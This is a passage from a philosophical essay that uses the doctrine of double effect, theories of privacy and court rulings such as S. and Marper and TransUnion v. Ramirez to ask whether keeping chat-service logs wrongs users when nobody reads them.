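In another of Thomson's cases, Alfred wants his dying wife to die sooner and buys what he thinks is poison, but it is in fact the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks that surely he may give it to her. McMahan replies that Alfred may give it to her, but not in order to kill her. McMahan even thinks that if the medicine is so expensive that Alfred has no duty to part with it, bystanders should encourage him to go ahead while he believes he is murdering her. Similarly, a commander may send a skilled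 pilot who wants to kill the children instead of an incompetent one who wants only to hit the facility. On this view, a wrongful intention makes the agent's own act impermissible but gives other people little reason to prevent it. If C's managers were the only people who could run the service, and the board could stop them from reading the logs, the board might rightly leave them in charge.

### A fault in the act or in the reasoning

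Scanlon explains the case of the bombers without giving intention any basic role. In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, he treats moral principles as claims about which considerations count for and against an act, and he holds that an act is wrong if the considerations against it are decisive. Suppose a man breaks a promise to make money. We may criticise him for treating the money as a good enough reason, but the act is wrong because he promised. His reasoning is flawed because he ignored the promise's importance, so the flaw can't be the source of that importance.

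One of Scanlon's hospital cases applies this where intention seems to matter most. A patient will die without a drug that the hospital has, and if he dies, his organs will save five others. Everyone Scanlon consulted thought that the doctors may not withhold the drug. Scanlon's explanation is that they have a duty to treat the patient, not, as it may seem, that they would be aiming at his death. Other people's need for his organs doesn't justify an exception to that duty, Scanlon argues, because each person has a special claim to his own body. In war, similarly, a principle permits deadly force for a military objective if the attackers take care and the expected deaths are proportionate. Demoralising civilians is not a military objective, so a raid that destroys a munitions plant and also demoralises the public is permissible if, and only if, it would be permissible as a raid on the plant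 alone.

A similar principle for logs might allow a firm to keep conversations securely for as long as it needs them to run the service. If C's logs were useful only for leverage, storing them would break this principle, and we could explain why without mentioning the managers' intentions. But C's logs are as useful for tracing faults as A's, so the principle allows 90 days in both cases. On Scanlon's account, the managers in C reason appallingly and will act wrongly as soon as they threaten anyone, but so far storing the logs is as permissible as in A.

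Critics ask why the principle about war should count military objectives but exclude terror. Many people who fight wars see frightening the enemy's population into surrender as a military advantage, so Cavanaugh (2014), in *Double-effect Reasoning Defended*, finds Scanlon's exclusion of it ad hoc. McMahan adds a third bomber, whose enemy will surrender if support for the war falls below a certain level in a referendum. This bomber kills enough of the war's civilian supporters to bring support below that level. His bombing leads directly to victory in a just war and doesn't rely on terror. If destroying a factory can justify civilian deaths only because it helps to win the war, McMahan thinks it is hard for Scanlon to explain why this bomber may not win it more directly.

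Wołk (2025), in *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, defends Scanlon on the ground that he derives his exceptions by asking which principles nobody could reasonably reject, rather than making them up case by case. This method is more convincing when applied to user logs than to the two bombers. Users can clearly object to a principle that lets firms store their secrets in order to threaten them, because users bear the danger and gain nothing. The children in the hospital die under either bomber, so it is harder to say what they would gain from a principle that permits one bombing and forbids the other.

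In his 2008 book Scanlon also argued that permissibility applies only to options a person can choose, and that people can't choose what to see as a reason. His example is a woman who saves the life of a man she hates because his death would enrich her political opponent. If she can't bring herself to care about him, it is pointless to tell her to save him for a better reason. McMahan replies that her reason is unattractive but not wrongful, so a defender of double effect doesn't object to what she does. He also describes someone who could save a stranger at trivial cost but can't see the stranger's need as a reason to do so. Scanlon's argument seems to imply that this person does nothing wrong by walking away, which is hard to accept. In any case, C's managers can reconsider whether the law against fraud justifies blackmail, and they can give up their plan.

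### What can the victims complain of?

Frances Kamm, another critic of double effect, argues that if the tactical bomber may drop his bombs, the terror bomber's victims can't point to anything affecting them as a reason why he should not drop his. They have no right to have him refrain merely because he would be acting on a bad intention. By the same reasoning, C's users can't complain about the storage unless A's users can too, because both groups were treated the same way.

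McMahan tests this argument with a case called the Altruistic Killer. A villain is about to murder an innocent man. You could stop the villain only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones, so it is permissible to let the man die. You are unusually generous and would normally accept the broken bones, but you notice that the man's organs could save several other people, so you decide not to rescue him. Then, because the villain might damage the organs, you shoot the man in the head yourself, breaking your bones anyway. Since you were not going to rescue him, the villain would otherwise have killed him at that moment, so the man seems unable to object to the shooting on the basis of its effect on him. Yet it seems clear that you may not kill him.

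Kamm and Thomson both think that killing is often worse than letting die. If they condemn the Altruistic Killer for that reason, they accept that a fact about the agent can make an act wrong even when the victim is no worse off. McMahan suggests that the same may then be true of intention. But the cases differ, because a witness could see whether you or the villain shot the man but couldn't tell the two bombers apart by watching them. A critic could hold that people have a right not to be killed by you, but no further right about what you are thinking when you act. Consequentialists can deny that killing is in itself worse than letting die.

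In *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (Quinn, 1989), Warren Quinn tried to explain why victims should care about intention. He argued that when an agent makes a choice that double effect condemns, he offensively presumes that the victim is available for his purposes. In what Quinn called direct agency, the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and they are harmed at least partly as a result. In indirect agency, the agent either doesn't intend to involve them in this way, or the involvement he intends doesn't contribute to their harm. Direct agency isn't always wrong on this view, but it needs a stronger justification than indirect agency that does equal harm.

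The managers in C and D certainly treat users as available for their purposes. The engineers in B may do so too. They store people's conversations because these help them find faults, and the harm comes partly from the storage. Taken literally, Quinn's definition makes B a case of direct agency, although nobody there wished users harm.

McMahan's *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) raises a similar problem. Suppose you ask your rich uncle to go out in the rain and close your car windows, and lightning kills him. You involved him for your own purposes and he died, but you did nothing objectionable. Quinn can exclude this case because he applies his distinction only to acts that would violate a right regardless of the agent's intention, and asking an uncle to close some windows violates no right. But suppose you send him out hoping lightning will kill him so that you inherit his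 money. The request still violates none of his rights, so Quinn can't explain why it is worse than the innocent one. The same restriction causes trouble with logs, because Quinn's distinction doesn't apply to B or D if users have no right against 90 days of storage, and if they do have one, that right may count against both.

### The problem of closeness

Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the terror bomber doesn't strictly need anyone to die. He only needs the civilians to look dead until the government surrenders. If they all turned out to be alive a week later, his plan would still have worked. If he intends only what his plan requires, he doesn't intend their deaths, and the doctrine of double effect no longer condemns him for intending them.

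Philippa Foot's example makes this way of arguing look ridiculous. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping a party of explorers inside as flood water rises. They blow him up with dynamite and say they intended only to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him. The natural reply is that being blown to pieces is too close to dying for anyone to intend one and not the other. But Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, find this notion of closeness obscure. It can also count too many deaths as intended. McMahan (1994) describes a woman who can stop a murderous attacker only with a flame-thrower. Followers of Aquinas want to say that she intends to disable him and merely foresees his death, but burning a man at close range is about as close to killing him as bombing civilians is to killing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that nobody has clearly solved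 the problem. Experiments also suggest that people more readily call an effect intentional when they disapprove of it, so our sense of what is "too close" may already depend on a moral judgment.

C's managers could borrow Bennett's argument and say that they don't intend to publish anything, since a threat works best if they never have to carry it out. They would be right, but it wouldn't help them much, because they do intend to frighten people into doing what they want, and that is bad enough.

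Closeness is a bigger problem for the engineers in A. Suppose an engineer opens a conversation to find the cause of a fault, and it happens to be about the user's pregnancy. She wanted only to find the error, but she had to read the conversation to do it. Learning about the pregnancy is a side effect on a narrow view of intention, but on a broader view it is so close to reading the text that she intends both, so she has intentionally intruded on the user's privacy to repair the software.

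### Moschella's defence

Moschella (2023) argues in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* that the doctrine looks arbitrary because its critics have detached it from the natural law theory in which it began. In the version Moschella defends, reason directs people towards certain basic goods, including life and health, knowledge, friendship and integrity. It is always wrong to choose to damage one of these goods, even reluctantly and as a means, because doing so sets one's will against it. The same rule could not cover side effects, since every choice neglects some good, as when someone spends the evening writing a paper instead of seeing friends.

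Side effects therefore have to pass a different test, which is usually fairness. For example, a bomber can ask whether he would still attack if the people living near the target were his own country's citizens. The engineers in A can ask whether they would accept 90 days of storage if the conversations were their own. Moschella doesn't think the test is to add up benefits and harms, because the basic goods have no common measure.

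Moschella's theory explains, to people who accept it, why intention should matter, but its strictest rule may not cover case C. Privacy is not on Moschella's list of basic goods, and someone can threaten to publish a conversation without trying to damage anything on the list. The more natural complaint is that the managers treat users unfairly, which they can do without intending harm.

Uwe Steinhoff argues that the appeal of double effect disappears in examples where only the intention varies. Alan burns down a house because somebody has paid him to burn it, knowing that the fire will kill a person inside. Bobby burns down a house because somebody has paid him to kill the person inside. Both men regret the death but care more about the money. Moschella agrees with Steinhoff that the two men are equally culpable, but doesn't think this refutes the doctrine. Double effect permits side effects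 only when there is a good enough reason for them, and Alan has no such reason.

Moschella gives a good reason to think that it can, using a pair of cases. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can divert it onto a track where it will kill one, a politician whose policies you consider harmful. In one version you intend only to save the five. In the other you also intend the politician's death, to get rid of her policies. Moschella thinks that only the second act is wrong, and asks what you could honestly tell the politician's husband afterwards. Unlike D's managers, B's managers could honestly tell their users that they had kept the conversations only to trace faults.

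The husband would surely care about the difference, but he might care because of what it tells him about you, which Thomson can accept. It is also hard to believe that having a bad second reason for saving five people means you should have let them die. A defender of double effect has to say that you should have diverted the trolley for the good reason alone, as McMahan says of Alfred.

Moschella concludes that double effect depends on some theory of this kind. Wołk objects that many people use it without one. American and British medical guidelines on pain relief rely on it, as does the US Defense Department's manual on the law of war. Doctors and soldiers can follow these documents without knowing anything about Aquinas.

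### The friend who is planning a comic novel

Scanlon does think that intentions can matter indirectly. Suppose a man distraught about his personal life confides in a friend who seems sympathetic. The friend actually finds him ludicrous and, while listening, plans to turn the story into a comic novel. Scanlon thinks the man may have something to complain about even if the friend never writes a word of it. Both understand that he would not reveal these things to someone who was laughing at him, yet the friend lets him carry on. What the friend does wrong is continue the conversation on a false basis. In a similar example, a woman listens to a friend's election strategy while secretly planning to run for the same post. She is free to want the post, but it is wrong to let him go on talking.

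In C, unlike in these cases, no person is listening to the user. A program replies to her, and the managers haven't read what she typed. But Scanlon objects to letting someone continue under a misunderstanding, and the managers can do that without reading anything. They could also easily avoid it by giving up their plan or telling users about it.

It is less obvious that users assume anything about the firm's aims, because friends have some idea of what they expect from each other, while a user may never have thought about storage. Scanlon's other example, a hospital, is a better comparison. Patients let strangers drug them and operate on them on the understanding that the staff are trying to make them better. They accept that someone else may need the operating room first. Few of them consciously think that the staff won't make them worse in order to help another patient, but they would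 not have come in if they had doubted it. Similarly, a woman who tells a chat service about her affair presumably relies on the firm not wanting to use the information against her. Her complaint is stronger if the firm has published a purpose, because it has then told her what to assume. A man who asks for a pancake recipe can't make this complaint, because he would probably have typed the same words whatever the managers wanted.

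We can test whether the wrong lies in the intention or in the broken understanding by changing one without the other. Suppose a firm promises to store nothing but keeps conversations for 90 days purely to trace faults. Its intention is harmless, but users who confided because of the promise have the complaint that Scanlon describes. Now suppose that C's managers announce on the login page that they collect conversations to put pressure on people, and a reckless user confides in the service anyway. She is not mistaken about their intention. The managers may still wrong her, but they do so by threatening her, which is an act and not just an intention. This suggests that in the original case C, the intention matters because users are mistaken about it.

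Scanlon suspects that even this may give intention too large a role. The hospital's side of the understanding could be only that it will treat patients properly, and that benefits to other people don't justify making anyone worse. A chat service's equivalent would be a promise to keep conversations only as long as the service needs them. C's managers keep that promise, since tracing faults would justify 90 days anyway. They betray users only if the understanding was also about the firm's aims, as it clearly is with the friend who is planning a novel. People who use the service as a tool may care only about what the firm does with their words, while those who treat it as a confidant probably care about its aims as well.

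Lillehammer describes a wrong that doesn't depend on any misunderstanding. Someone tells your friends, in front of you, that the judges of a talent contest turned away from your performance in disgust. The story is true and would have come out eventually, but the speaker tells it just to humiliate you. Lillehammer thinks this aim is enough to explain why the act is wrong, because it is part of what makes the act a humiliation.

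To test this view on logs, suppose a manager's former girlfriend stops using the service. He then decides to keep her conversations for the rest of the ordinary 90-day retention period, purely because he enjoys having power over her. He formed this aim only after she left, so she had no false belief about his aims when she confided. He will never read the conversations or mention them to her. If keeping them is still wrong, his aim seems to be the only thing that could make it wrong.

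### The managers who ran out of time

The managers in case C would have read the conversations if they had had time, so C was riskier than A even though the results were the same. Suppose the managers have a one-in-five chance of finding time to read any given 90-day batch. Most batches will then be deleted unread, as in C. But a year contains about four batches, and the chance that the managers read at least one of them is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. The managers' intention therefore has predictive significance, and anyone who learned of the plan in January would have had a strong reason to stop it.

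Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, examines similar cases in which a harmless step may lead to a serious wrong. One man buys rat poison to kill his wife. Another buys it to kill rats, but foresees that he will probably also use some on his wife. Both purchases seem impermissible, although only the first man buys the poison intending to kill her. Similarly, a firm might keep logs to trace faults while knowing that its managers will probably use them for blackmail. If the danger is as great as in C, the firm's honest purpose does little to justify keeping them.

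Risk can't explain every case, however. A man who shoots at his enemy's chest has attempted murder even if the enemy is wearing a bulletproof vest and was never in danger. A man who buys poison to kill his wife acts wrongly even if he has another poison at home and would otherwise have used that. Markoč argues that buying poison in order to kill someone is a step towards killing her, so the reasons against the killing are also reasons against the step. But merely buying poison is permissible, since a person can buy it without going on to murder anyone. It can even be a duty. In another of Markoč's cases, a man must get rid of the rats that frighten his daughter, and poison is the only way to do it. He ought to buy the poison even though he predicts that he will use it on his wife, and he ought not to use it on her. Similarly, a firm that is under a court order to preserve conversations but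 doesn't trust its managers has to keep the logs and keep the managers away from them.

Finally, suppose that C's managers believe they can open the log store but can't. A and C now carry the same risk and have the same result, and the managers resemble the man who shoots at the bulletproof vest. McMahan can say that they act impermissibly because of what they are trying to do. Thomson can reply that their attempt shows what kind of people they are but doesn't make the storage any worse than in A. Users who would never have confided in the service if they had known the managers' plans can still make Scanlon's complaint.

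## Does storing data wrong anyone if nobody reads it and nothing happens?

In cases A and C, the service deletes its users' conversations after 90 days, and nobody has read them. A public dispute over a much larger store of mostly unread messages began in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were collecting internet and phone data in bulk for analysts to search. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, and the US senator Rand Paul said this invaded people's privacy. Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, said the way the agency ran two of its programs protected Americans' privacy, and NSA officials told the journalist Steven Levy much the same.

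Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, argues that the two sides were using different definitions of privacy. On the control account, people lose privacy as soon as they lose control of information about themselves, so the agencies had invaded the privacy of millions. On the access account, people lose privacy only when somebody accesses the information, so the agencies had invaded the privacy only of those whose messages analysts had read. Macnish accepts the access account, as the agencies did, but thinks they did harm anyway.

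If the control account is correct, and people have a right to this control, the firms in A and C may both have wronged their users on the day they stored the conversations. It would not matter what the managers wanted or what happened during the next 90 days.

### The diary in the coffee shop

Julie Inness gave the fullest defence of the control account in a 1992 book. She described privacy as a kind of freedom that people have when they control the line between public and private in certain intimate areas of their lives. Macnish's main counterexample is a man who leaves his diary on a table in a coffee shop and returns half an hour later to find it on a stranger's table. She tells him she saw him leave without it and has kept it shut so that nobody could read it. The man lost control of his diary for 30 minutes, but Macnish thinks he lost no privacy.

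Macnish then supposes that the man is a public figure and that the diary could damage his career. If the stranger reads it out of curiosity, lies about it and does nothing more, the man loses only his privacy. If she reads it and demands £100,000 to keep quiet, he also loses his security. In a third version, she spends the half hour on the phone without opening the diary, guesses from his face that it contains something scandalous, and demands the £100,000 anyway. Macnish thinks the man is worse off in this version, where his privacy is intact, than in the first, where she reads the diary but makes no demand. The managers in C could bluff in the same way, and a user who remembers what she typed would be frightened even if they had never opened her conversations.

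Macnish concludes that control is neither necessary nor sufficient for privacy. The unopened diary shows only that control is not necessary, because someone can lose control and keep privacy. Showing that control is not sufficient requires a case where someone keeps control and loses privacy. A possible example is a woman who chooses to show a friend a personal letter. Inness thinks the woman loses no privacy, because she has let the friend into her private realm. Macnish thinks she gives up a little privacy in exchange for intimacy, which is worth more. Both descriptions sound natural, so the letter is weak evidence for either account.

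Inness also argued that the access account mistakes real violations for mere threats. Suppose a peeping Tom looks through her bedroom window and she hides under the bed. He doesn't see her, but she would accuse him of invading her privacy, not of threatening it. Macnish replies that the man does invade a private space by looking into the bedroom, and that people confronting a peeping Tom don't choose their words for moral precision. This answers the bedroom case well, but it is harder to say whether a log store on a company's own computers is the user's private space.

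### The eavesdropper who hears nothing

A person can lose privacy without anybody violating her right to it, as when she invites strangers to watch her at home. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2020), in *Too Much Info*, therefore ask what violates the right, and they defend a version of the control account. In their main example, Smith secretly taps his neighbour Jones's telephone, but Jones is on holiday for months and never uses it, so Smith hears no conversations. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt think he still clearly violates Jones's right to privacy, which the access account can't explain.

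Mainz and Uhrenfeldt distinguish three kinds of control. A person has "positive control" over information if she can share it with somebody when she wants to. She has "republican control" if nobody else is able to get it, and "negative control" if she can stop anyone who tries to get it. They think the right to privacy protects only negative control. If a man starts to describe his sex life and a colleague puts his fingers in his ears, the man loses positive control, but it would be absurd to say that the colleague has violated his privacy. Leaving out republican control lets them agree with Thomson about a neighbour who invents an X-ray device that can see through walls. The invention ends your republican control, but the neighbour doesn't violate your right until he points the device at your house.

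On their account, the loss of control must also be involuntary and caused by something another person did and is responsible for. They agree with Macnish that nobody violates the diary owner's right in the coffee shop, but their reason is that he forgot the diary himself. If the wind had blown it out of his open bag, and a helpful passer-by had unavoidably read a few lines while picking it up, nobody would have violated his right either.

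Mainz and Uhrenfeldt conclude that the NSA violates people's right to privacy by storing their messages, even if no employee ever looks at them. It isn't clear that this follows, because by their own definition people lose negative control only when somebody tries to get the information. An agency that never tries to open a message resembles the neighbour who hasn't yet pointed his device at anyone. They could reply that collecting the messages already counts as trying. That may be true of an agency that intercepts messages, but users in case A typed their conversations into the service themselves. They lost control involuntarily if the firm had promised to store nothing, but not if they knew it would keep the conversations for 90 days.

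The wiretap is also an awkward example for the view that storage can wrong people regardless of intention, because Smith wants to listen. If a telephone engineer left the same device on Jones's line by mistake and nobody listened, Jones would be just as exposed. But it doesn't sound right to say that the engineer violated Jones's privacy, only that he was careless with it. If Smith's aim explains the difference, the example supports the view that intention matters.

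In *An Indirect Argument for the Access Theory of Privacy*, Mainz (2021) later suggested that Smith only attempts to violate Jones's right, like the man who shoots at a bulletproof vest. Mainz now argues that the control account can avoid the standard counterexamples only by turning into the access account. To avoid them, a control theorist has to say that people keep control whenever a snooper fails, even by luck, as when lightning kills him just before he looks. But then nobody loses control until somebody gets the information, so the two accounts give the same verdict in every case.

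Leonhard Menges (2020) offers control theorists another option. As Mainz explains, Menges borrows it from a kind of example well known in debates about free will. Jones decides to shoot Smith. Unknown to Jones, Black is ready to make him do it if he hesitates. Jones doesn't hesitate, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, but the shooting was still his own doing. Menges calls this "source control". On his view, a person has privacy about a fact as long as she is the right kind of source of any flow of that information to other people. If a firm stores a conversation and nobody reads it, the information hasn't flowed to anyone, so the user keeps her privacy even though she couldn't have stopped the firm from reading it.

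In Mainz's objection, outsiders are wiretapping everyone in a town. All the residents then choose to move into glass houses with thin walls, where the same outsiders and anyone walking past can see and hear everything. On Menges's view, the residents now have more privacy than before, because they chose to let the information out. This is hard to believe if privacy is a condition people are in, though the outsiders have stopped wronging them. The disagreement doesn't affect cases A and C, because Menges and the access theorists agree that users keep their privacy when nobody reads their conversations.

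That agreement depends on who or what counts as a reader. Macnish assumes that a human being gets the information, but notes that the agencies used automated systems to search their data for key words. If a search by a program counts as access, the agencies invaded privacy on an enormous scale even under the access account. Users invite a chat program to process their messages, since it has to do so to answer them, but they may not have invited a second program to search old conversations for signs of debt or illness. If access means that somebody comes to know something, as Mainz suggests, the second program gets no access. But once it has labeled a user's account, employees can treat her differently without reading her messages.

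### Fear and exposure

Macnish gives two reasons why losing control of data is harmful even when nobody reads it. One is that people feel vulnerable. A gay man in an intolerant society who loses a diary about his sexuality loses his sense of security, whether or not anyone opens it. The other is that people who think the government has their messages may stay away from lawful demonstrations. Bentham designed the panopticon, a prison, to exploit the same effect. Prisoners could never tell whether the warder in the central tower was watching, so Bentham expected them to behave as if they were always being watched.

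This harm depends on what people believe. If users in case A have never thought about storage, they feel no fear, and a firm could avoid causing any by keeping quiet about its logs. A false rumour that a firm was storing conversations would cause the same fear even if the firm stored nothing. So vulnerability in this sense is a good reason to object to some retention policies, but it can't explain how secret storage would wrong anyone.

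The other reason is risk. Macnish uses an analysis by Hélène Hermansson and Sven Ove Hansson, who distinguish the people who decide on a risk, those who benefit from it and those exposed to it. Jonathan Wolff developed this into five arrangements, which the table below illustrates with three people.

| Who bears the cost | Who benefits | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ann | Ann | A gambler bets her own money |
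| Ann | Ann | Ben | A government makes motorcyclists wear helmets |
| Ann | Ben | Ann | A firefighter enters a burning building to save someone |
| Ann | Ben | Ben | Bankers before the 2008 crash take risks with other people's money |
| Ann | Ben | Cara | A judge settles a dispute between two people |

While the man has his diary, he decides what to reveal and gains or loses by it, like the gambler. When the stranger has it, she is in the bankers' position, because she could sell his secrets and keep the money while he lost his reputation. Macnish thinks the man is therefore actually vulnerable and doesn't just feel that way. If the man can't find out whether she has read the diary, it is prudent for him to act as if she has.

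The managers in C are also in the bankers' position. The firm in A is harder to classify. Its users benefit from a service that breaks down less often, and in that respect it resembles the government that requires helmets. But the firm benefits too, and it doesn't share its users' embarrassment if the conversations get out, so it has some incentive to keep more than they would choose.

### When the danger passes

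Suppose the firm deletes the conversations after 90 days and the users never learn they were in any danger. One can argue that they have nothing to complain about. Their lives went exactly as they would have without the risk, so they have no loss to be compensated for. The risk also came partly from ignorance. If no thief was ever going to come, somebody who knew all the facts would have put the chance of theft at zero. Every driver also exposes pedestrians to a small risk, and if that wrongs each pedestrian who gets home safely, nobody can drive to the shops without wronging hundreds of people.

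Suppose a man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and the stranger sleeps on. Surely the man has wronged him, even if the stranger never finds out. The stranger would have a complaint even if the man did it to win a bet and gave the winnings to famine relief, because the man risked the stranger's life without asking him. This suggests that we are not only condemning the man's character.

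The stranger and the pedestrian differ in ways that don't depend on luck. The driver takes care and the danger is tiny. Pedestrians also benefit from cars, since many drive and all buy things that came by road, while the stranger gets nothing from the bet. A reasonable conclusion is that exposing people to a risk wrongs them when the risk is too much to ask of them, given how large it is, what they get from it and how easily the person imposing it could have reduced it. If short pseudonymised logs would have served the engineers in A nearly as well, the firm wrongs its users by keeping full ones, even in a year without a theft. If the engineers need full logs and protect them well, the firm probably doesn't wrong its users by keeping them.

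This standard uses probabilities, as expected value does, but it applies them to each person separately. Suppose that each of a million users has a one-in-10,000 chance that a bored employee will read her conversations. On average, employees will read the conversations of 100 users. All million seem to have a complaint that the firm left their conversations open to its staff, because the firm treated them all the same way and could not have known in advance whose conversations employees would read. The 100 can also complain that somebody read theirs. If complaints depended on actual outcomes, only the 100 would have one. Even if everybody has a complaint, it doesn't follow that the firm should pay everybody, since most users lost nothing and paying them might leave less money for those who were harmed.

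### A master who never interferes

Some people object to the power that stored records give, even when there is no chance that anyone will abuse it. The objection comes from republicanism, a theory of freedom. Mainz recounts an example from Philip Pettit, the theory's best-known defender, in which a slave has a benevolent owner who never interferes, so the slave can do whatever he likes. Still, it seems strange to call the slave free, because the owner could interfere whenever he chose. Republican theorists call this relationship domination.

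The engineers in A may be so honest that they would never open a conversation without a good reason. On the republican view, users are still at their mercy if only that honesty stops them. The managers in C have the same power and worse intentions. If the power itself is objectionable, it is objectionable in both cases, even if both groups delete the conversations unread.

But people have this sort of power over one another all the time. Thomson's neighbour acquires it when he finishes his X-ray device. Jeffrey Reiman pointed out that burglars can break into houses, and that it would be absurd to conclude from this that nobody has privacy at home. This is why Mainz and Uhrenfeldt don't count the loss of republican control as a violation of the right to privacy.

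A republican can answer that burglars risk going to prison, while the slave owner answers to nobody. On this reading, the objection is to being able to open a conversation at will and get away with it, not to the bare ability to open it. A firm can address this objection by requiring two people to approve each search, keeping a record of every search for an outside auditor, or encrypting the conversations so that only the user has the key. If the engineers were never going to look, these measures change neither their intentions nor the outcome, but users no longer depend on the engineers' goodwill.

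The comparison with slavery also exaggerates what most firms can do. A slave owner has power over the slave's whole life, while a firm has only the power that comes from holding what a user has typed. It has much more power over a user who has described an affair than over one who has asked for a pancake recipe. Users can also leave the service, though the firm may keep their old conversations. Domination is more worrying when the state has the records, because it can imprison people as well as embarrass them. The argument gives anyone who keeps intimate records a strong reason to limit their power over users, but it is less convincing as proof that every unread log wrongs somebody.

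### Storage as an interference in European law

European judges have had to decide whether keeping people's records affects them before anyone uses the records. In 2001 English police arrested and charged two people, an 11-year-old boy, S., with attempted robbery and Michael Marper with harassing his partner. A court acquitted S., and prosecutors dropped Marper's case after the couple reconciled. Both asked the police to destroy their fingerprints and DNA samples, and the police refused. In the House of Lords, Lord Steyn doubted that merely keeping this material interfered with anyone's private life, and thought that any interference was very modest.

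In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the British government argued that keeping the two applicants' data had no direct or significant effect on them unless a match later linked them to a crime. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed. It held in paragraph 67 that the "mere storing" of data about a person's private life interferes with the right to respect for private life, regardless of any later use. It added that people may legitimately worry about future uses of their DNA, since nobody can predict what genetics will make possible.

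To decide whether the interference was a violation, the court asked whether the government had a legitimate aim and whether retention was proportionate to it. It accepted that detecting crime was a legitimate aim. The police database held 181,000 DNA profiles that people could have had destroyed under the old law. Of these, 8,251, about one in 22, had later been linked with crime scenes, for offences that included 109 murders. The court agreed that the larger database had helped to detect crime, but the figures didn't show that the police needed to keep everybody's records indefinitely.

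The judges objected most to the police's power to keep material from suspects of any age, for minor offences as well as serious ones, with no time limit. Scotland kept the DNA of unconvicted people only if they were adults charged with violent or sexual offences, and only for three years, which could be extended by two. The court unanimously found a violation. But it rejected S. and Marper's claims for £5,000 each for distress, because it thought the finding itself was sufficient redress.

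In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union reviewed a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of people's communications, though not their content. In passages later quoted by English judges in *Davis & Ors v SSHD*, the court noted that such records, taken together, can reveal people's daily habits, movements and social relationships. It said that a measure can interfere with privacy even if the information isn't sensitive and nobody has been inconvenienced. According to Judging the Charter's legal summary, the court treated keeping the data as one interference and access by the authorities as another. It then considered whether the interference was justified, and declared the directive invalid because it went beyond what was strictly necessary.

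Aims and expected results therefore matter in these cases, but only after the judges have found an interference. If we applied the same steps to the invented cases, the managers in C would fail because gaining leverage over users is not a legitimate aim. The firm in A has a legitimate aim, but it would have to show that it needs to keep full conversations for 90 days.

The rulings were about police powers and an EU directive, not a company's free choice to keep its own logs, which in Europe falls under data protection law, including purpose limitation. Both courts were deciding when a public authority has to justify itself, not whether unread storage is morally wrong or whether privacy is a matter of control or access. If keeping DNA did not count as an interference, the British government would never have had to defend keeping a child's DNA indefinitely. An ethical argument can follow the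 same order without relying on the law. Anyone who stores intimate information needs a good reason, and wrongs people by storing it without one. Even Macnish could accept this, because the risk to people is enough to require a reason.

### The letter in the desk drawer

The US Supreme Court considered unused records in a case about TransUnion, a credit reporting agency. TransUnion had marked some people's credit files as potential matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It used their names alone to do this, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion* (2021). One of these people, Sergio Ramirez, lost a car loan because of the alert, according to the law firm Goodwin (2021). He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts. TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them, including Ramirez, to third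 parties. The files of the other 6,332 had stayed inside the company during the period the case covered.

A federal appeals court had upheld damages for all 8,185 class members because it found that each had faced a material risk of harm. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four, ruling that only the 1,853 whose credit reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could sue for damages over the alerts in their files. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that "a letter that is not sent does not harm anyone", however insulting it is. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2021) describes this as a comparison to a defamatory letter left in the writer's desk drawer.

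The court was deciding who has standing, the right to bring a case in federal court. According to SCOTUSblog's summary, it held that only a person "concretely harmed" by a violation of the credit reporting law may seek damages for it in federal court. So TransUnion could have broken the law for all 8,185 people even though most of them could not sue there for money. Greenberg Traurig's *No Concrete Harm, No Standing* adds that the court distinguished damages from injunctions, which are orders to do something or stop doing it. A person might therefore be able to ask a court to prevent a future danger even if they can't get money for a past one.

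Jackson & Campbell's *SCOTUS Opinion* reports that Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, argued that TransUnion had violated duties it owed to each member of the class, and that this injured all of them enough for them to sue. The disagreement resembles the philosophical one. The majority looked for harm that had actually happened, while Thomas thought the company's failure to do what it owed these people was enough. The majority could be right about federal courts even if Thomas is right about ethics. For example, a friend who breaks a promise to you may wrong you without causing any harm that a court should compensate.

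Kavanaugh's comparison works well for reputation, which can suffer only if somebody else hears the accusation, but less well for secrets. If a man writes an insulting letter about you and leaves it in his drawer, you can hardly demand that he burn it. But if he copies your diary and locks the copy away unread, you can reasonably demand that he destroy it, although he hasn't sent it to anyone either. A stored conversation is more like the copied diary than the insulting letter, except that the user gave the firm her words, usually because she wanted an answer.

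## Who is to blame when records kept in good faith are later used for harm?

Someone who misuses a stored conversation may be impossible to find. In case B the thieves have disappeared, but the firm that kept the conversations to trace faults can still be held to account. The firm in case A ran the same system with the same safeguards, but nobody stole its conversations, so nobody will ever ask its managers to explain themselves.

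Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this kind of difference a standard problem in two 1976 papers, both titled *Moral Luck*. Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander can't feel, because the driver was the one who did it. His friends will tell him, correctly, that it wasn't his fault, but Williams noticed that they would also have doubts about him if he agreed too quickly.

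Nagel describes a driver who hasn't had his brakes checked recently. If a child runs out and he can't stop in time, he will blame himself for the death, but if no child runs out, he has only a minor lapse to reproach himself for and will probably never think of it. Most people believe that the death leaves him with far more to answer for, even though he had no control over where the child was. Most people also believe that nobody should be judged for what was outside their control, and Nagel thought these beliefs conflict.

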